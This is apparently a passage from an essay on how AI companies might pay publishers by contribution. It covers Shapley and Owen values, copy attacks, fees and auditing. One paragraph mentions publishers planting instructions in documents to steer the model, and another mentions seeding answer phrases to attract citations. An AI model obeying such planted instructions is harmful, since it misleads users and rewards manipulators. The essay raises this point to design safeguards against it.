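Lowering a page's score when it resembles other pages makes copying unprofitable. In 2019, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar proposed a rule for data markets that multiplies each Shapley value by exp(−λ × total similarity to the other items). The table uses λ = ln 2 and a similarity of 1 between copies, so each copy of a page halves the page's payment. The rule also reduces payments to honest publishers. Two that report the same fact independently receive only half the value between them, and A can still reduce B's income by copying B's page.

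A better remedy is to treat each publisher as one player, as described earlier, because extra pages with the same content then add nothing to its score. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in the 1970s, extends this approach to pages by dividing the total among publishers and then each publisher's share among its pages. It considers only orders that keep a publisher's pages together. For 20 pages from six publishers, two with four pages and four with three, this takes 1,728 utility measurements, far fewer than exact Shapley values for the pages would need.

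Both versions depend on knowing who owns each site. If A puts its copy on a site under another name, the software counts three publishers and A again collects 2/3. Preventing this requires identity checks. Grouping pages by content as well would help, but Cluster Shapley would split each group's credit by page, so the software would have to split it by owner instead. Grouping could also merge two similar but independent reports, and then neither publisher would be paid for confirming the other's.

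Publishers can also try to influence the model by planting instructions in their documents, like those TracLLM finds. A payment rule based on the log-likelihood of the answer would reward them for this, because the instructions contribute strongly to the answer. Any such rule needs a separate check for manipulation, and probably one for false content too.

### Contribution or a simpler fee

The main argument for paying publishers by contribution is that the money goes to pages that shaped answers. A fee for every retrieved page would also pay for documents the model ignored, and in Randl and colleagues' experiments these often included the retriever's first choice. A fee per citation would pay for links that had no effect on the answer. Khan and Bhuyan's planted-text test suggests that publishers might also attract citations by repeating likely answer phrases.

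A fee per crawl, paid each time a company's software downloads a page, is the easiest payment to check because publishers can count the downloads in their server logs. But one download may supply millions of answers or none, and the fee rewards sites for producing more pages whether or not anyone uses them. Citations are visible in the answers, so outsiders can count them in a sample. Contribution scores are much harder to verify because publishers have neither the prompts nor the model.

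Companies that license content don't need to measure individual answers, and Google also uses this approach. According to Erickson, its News AI pilot pays more than 200 publications for enhanced content rights and special forms of delivery. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) reported in October that Google was expanding its AI pilot. Negotiated licenses give publishers a more predictable income, but the amount may depend more on a publisher's bargaining power than on how useful its pages are.

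Contribution scores also take a lot of computation. With ten documents of 500 tokens each, 100 measurements process about 50 times as many document tokens as generating the original answer. Because monthly payments can be based on averages, a company could score one answer in 1,000, which would reduce the extra processing to about 5% of the original. This works well for large publishers, but a small site that appears in one of every 10,000 answers would appear about ten times in a monthly sample of 100,000, and its measured income would vary by about a third from month to month by chance. Averaging small sites' scores over a longer period, or sampling their answers more often, would reduce this variation.

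A payment scheme must also convert the scores into money. If each answer has a fixed sum to divide, a page that barely affected an answer the model wrote mostly from memory could receive the whole sum because no other page contributed more. If the sum grows with v(D) − v(∅), publishers may earn more from long answers than from short ones because long answers contain more tokens. Requiring a minimum contribution would help exclude pages that had little effect. Google's word "significantly" suggests that it may have such a requirement, but it has not disclosed the threshold.

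The most defensible arrangement would probably combine an access fee, which publishers can verify, with a contribution payment calculated for each publisher as a whole. To let an independent auditor check the contribution payments without publishing the prompts or the model, the company could provide a random sample of stored prompts, answers and utilities, and enough access to rerun some of the measurements. This arrangement would not settle whether AI companies owe money for training on the same pages. Danielle Coffey, who heads the publishers' group News/Media Alliance, told Digiday that payment for training material is "a question of legality, not preference".
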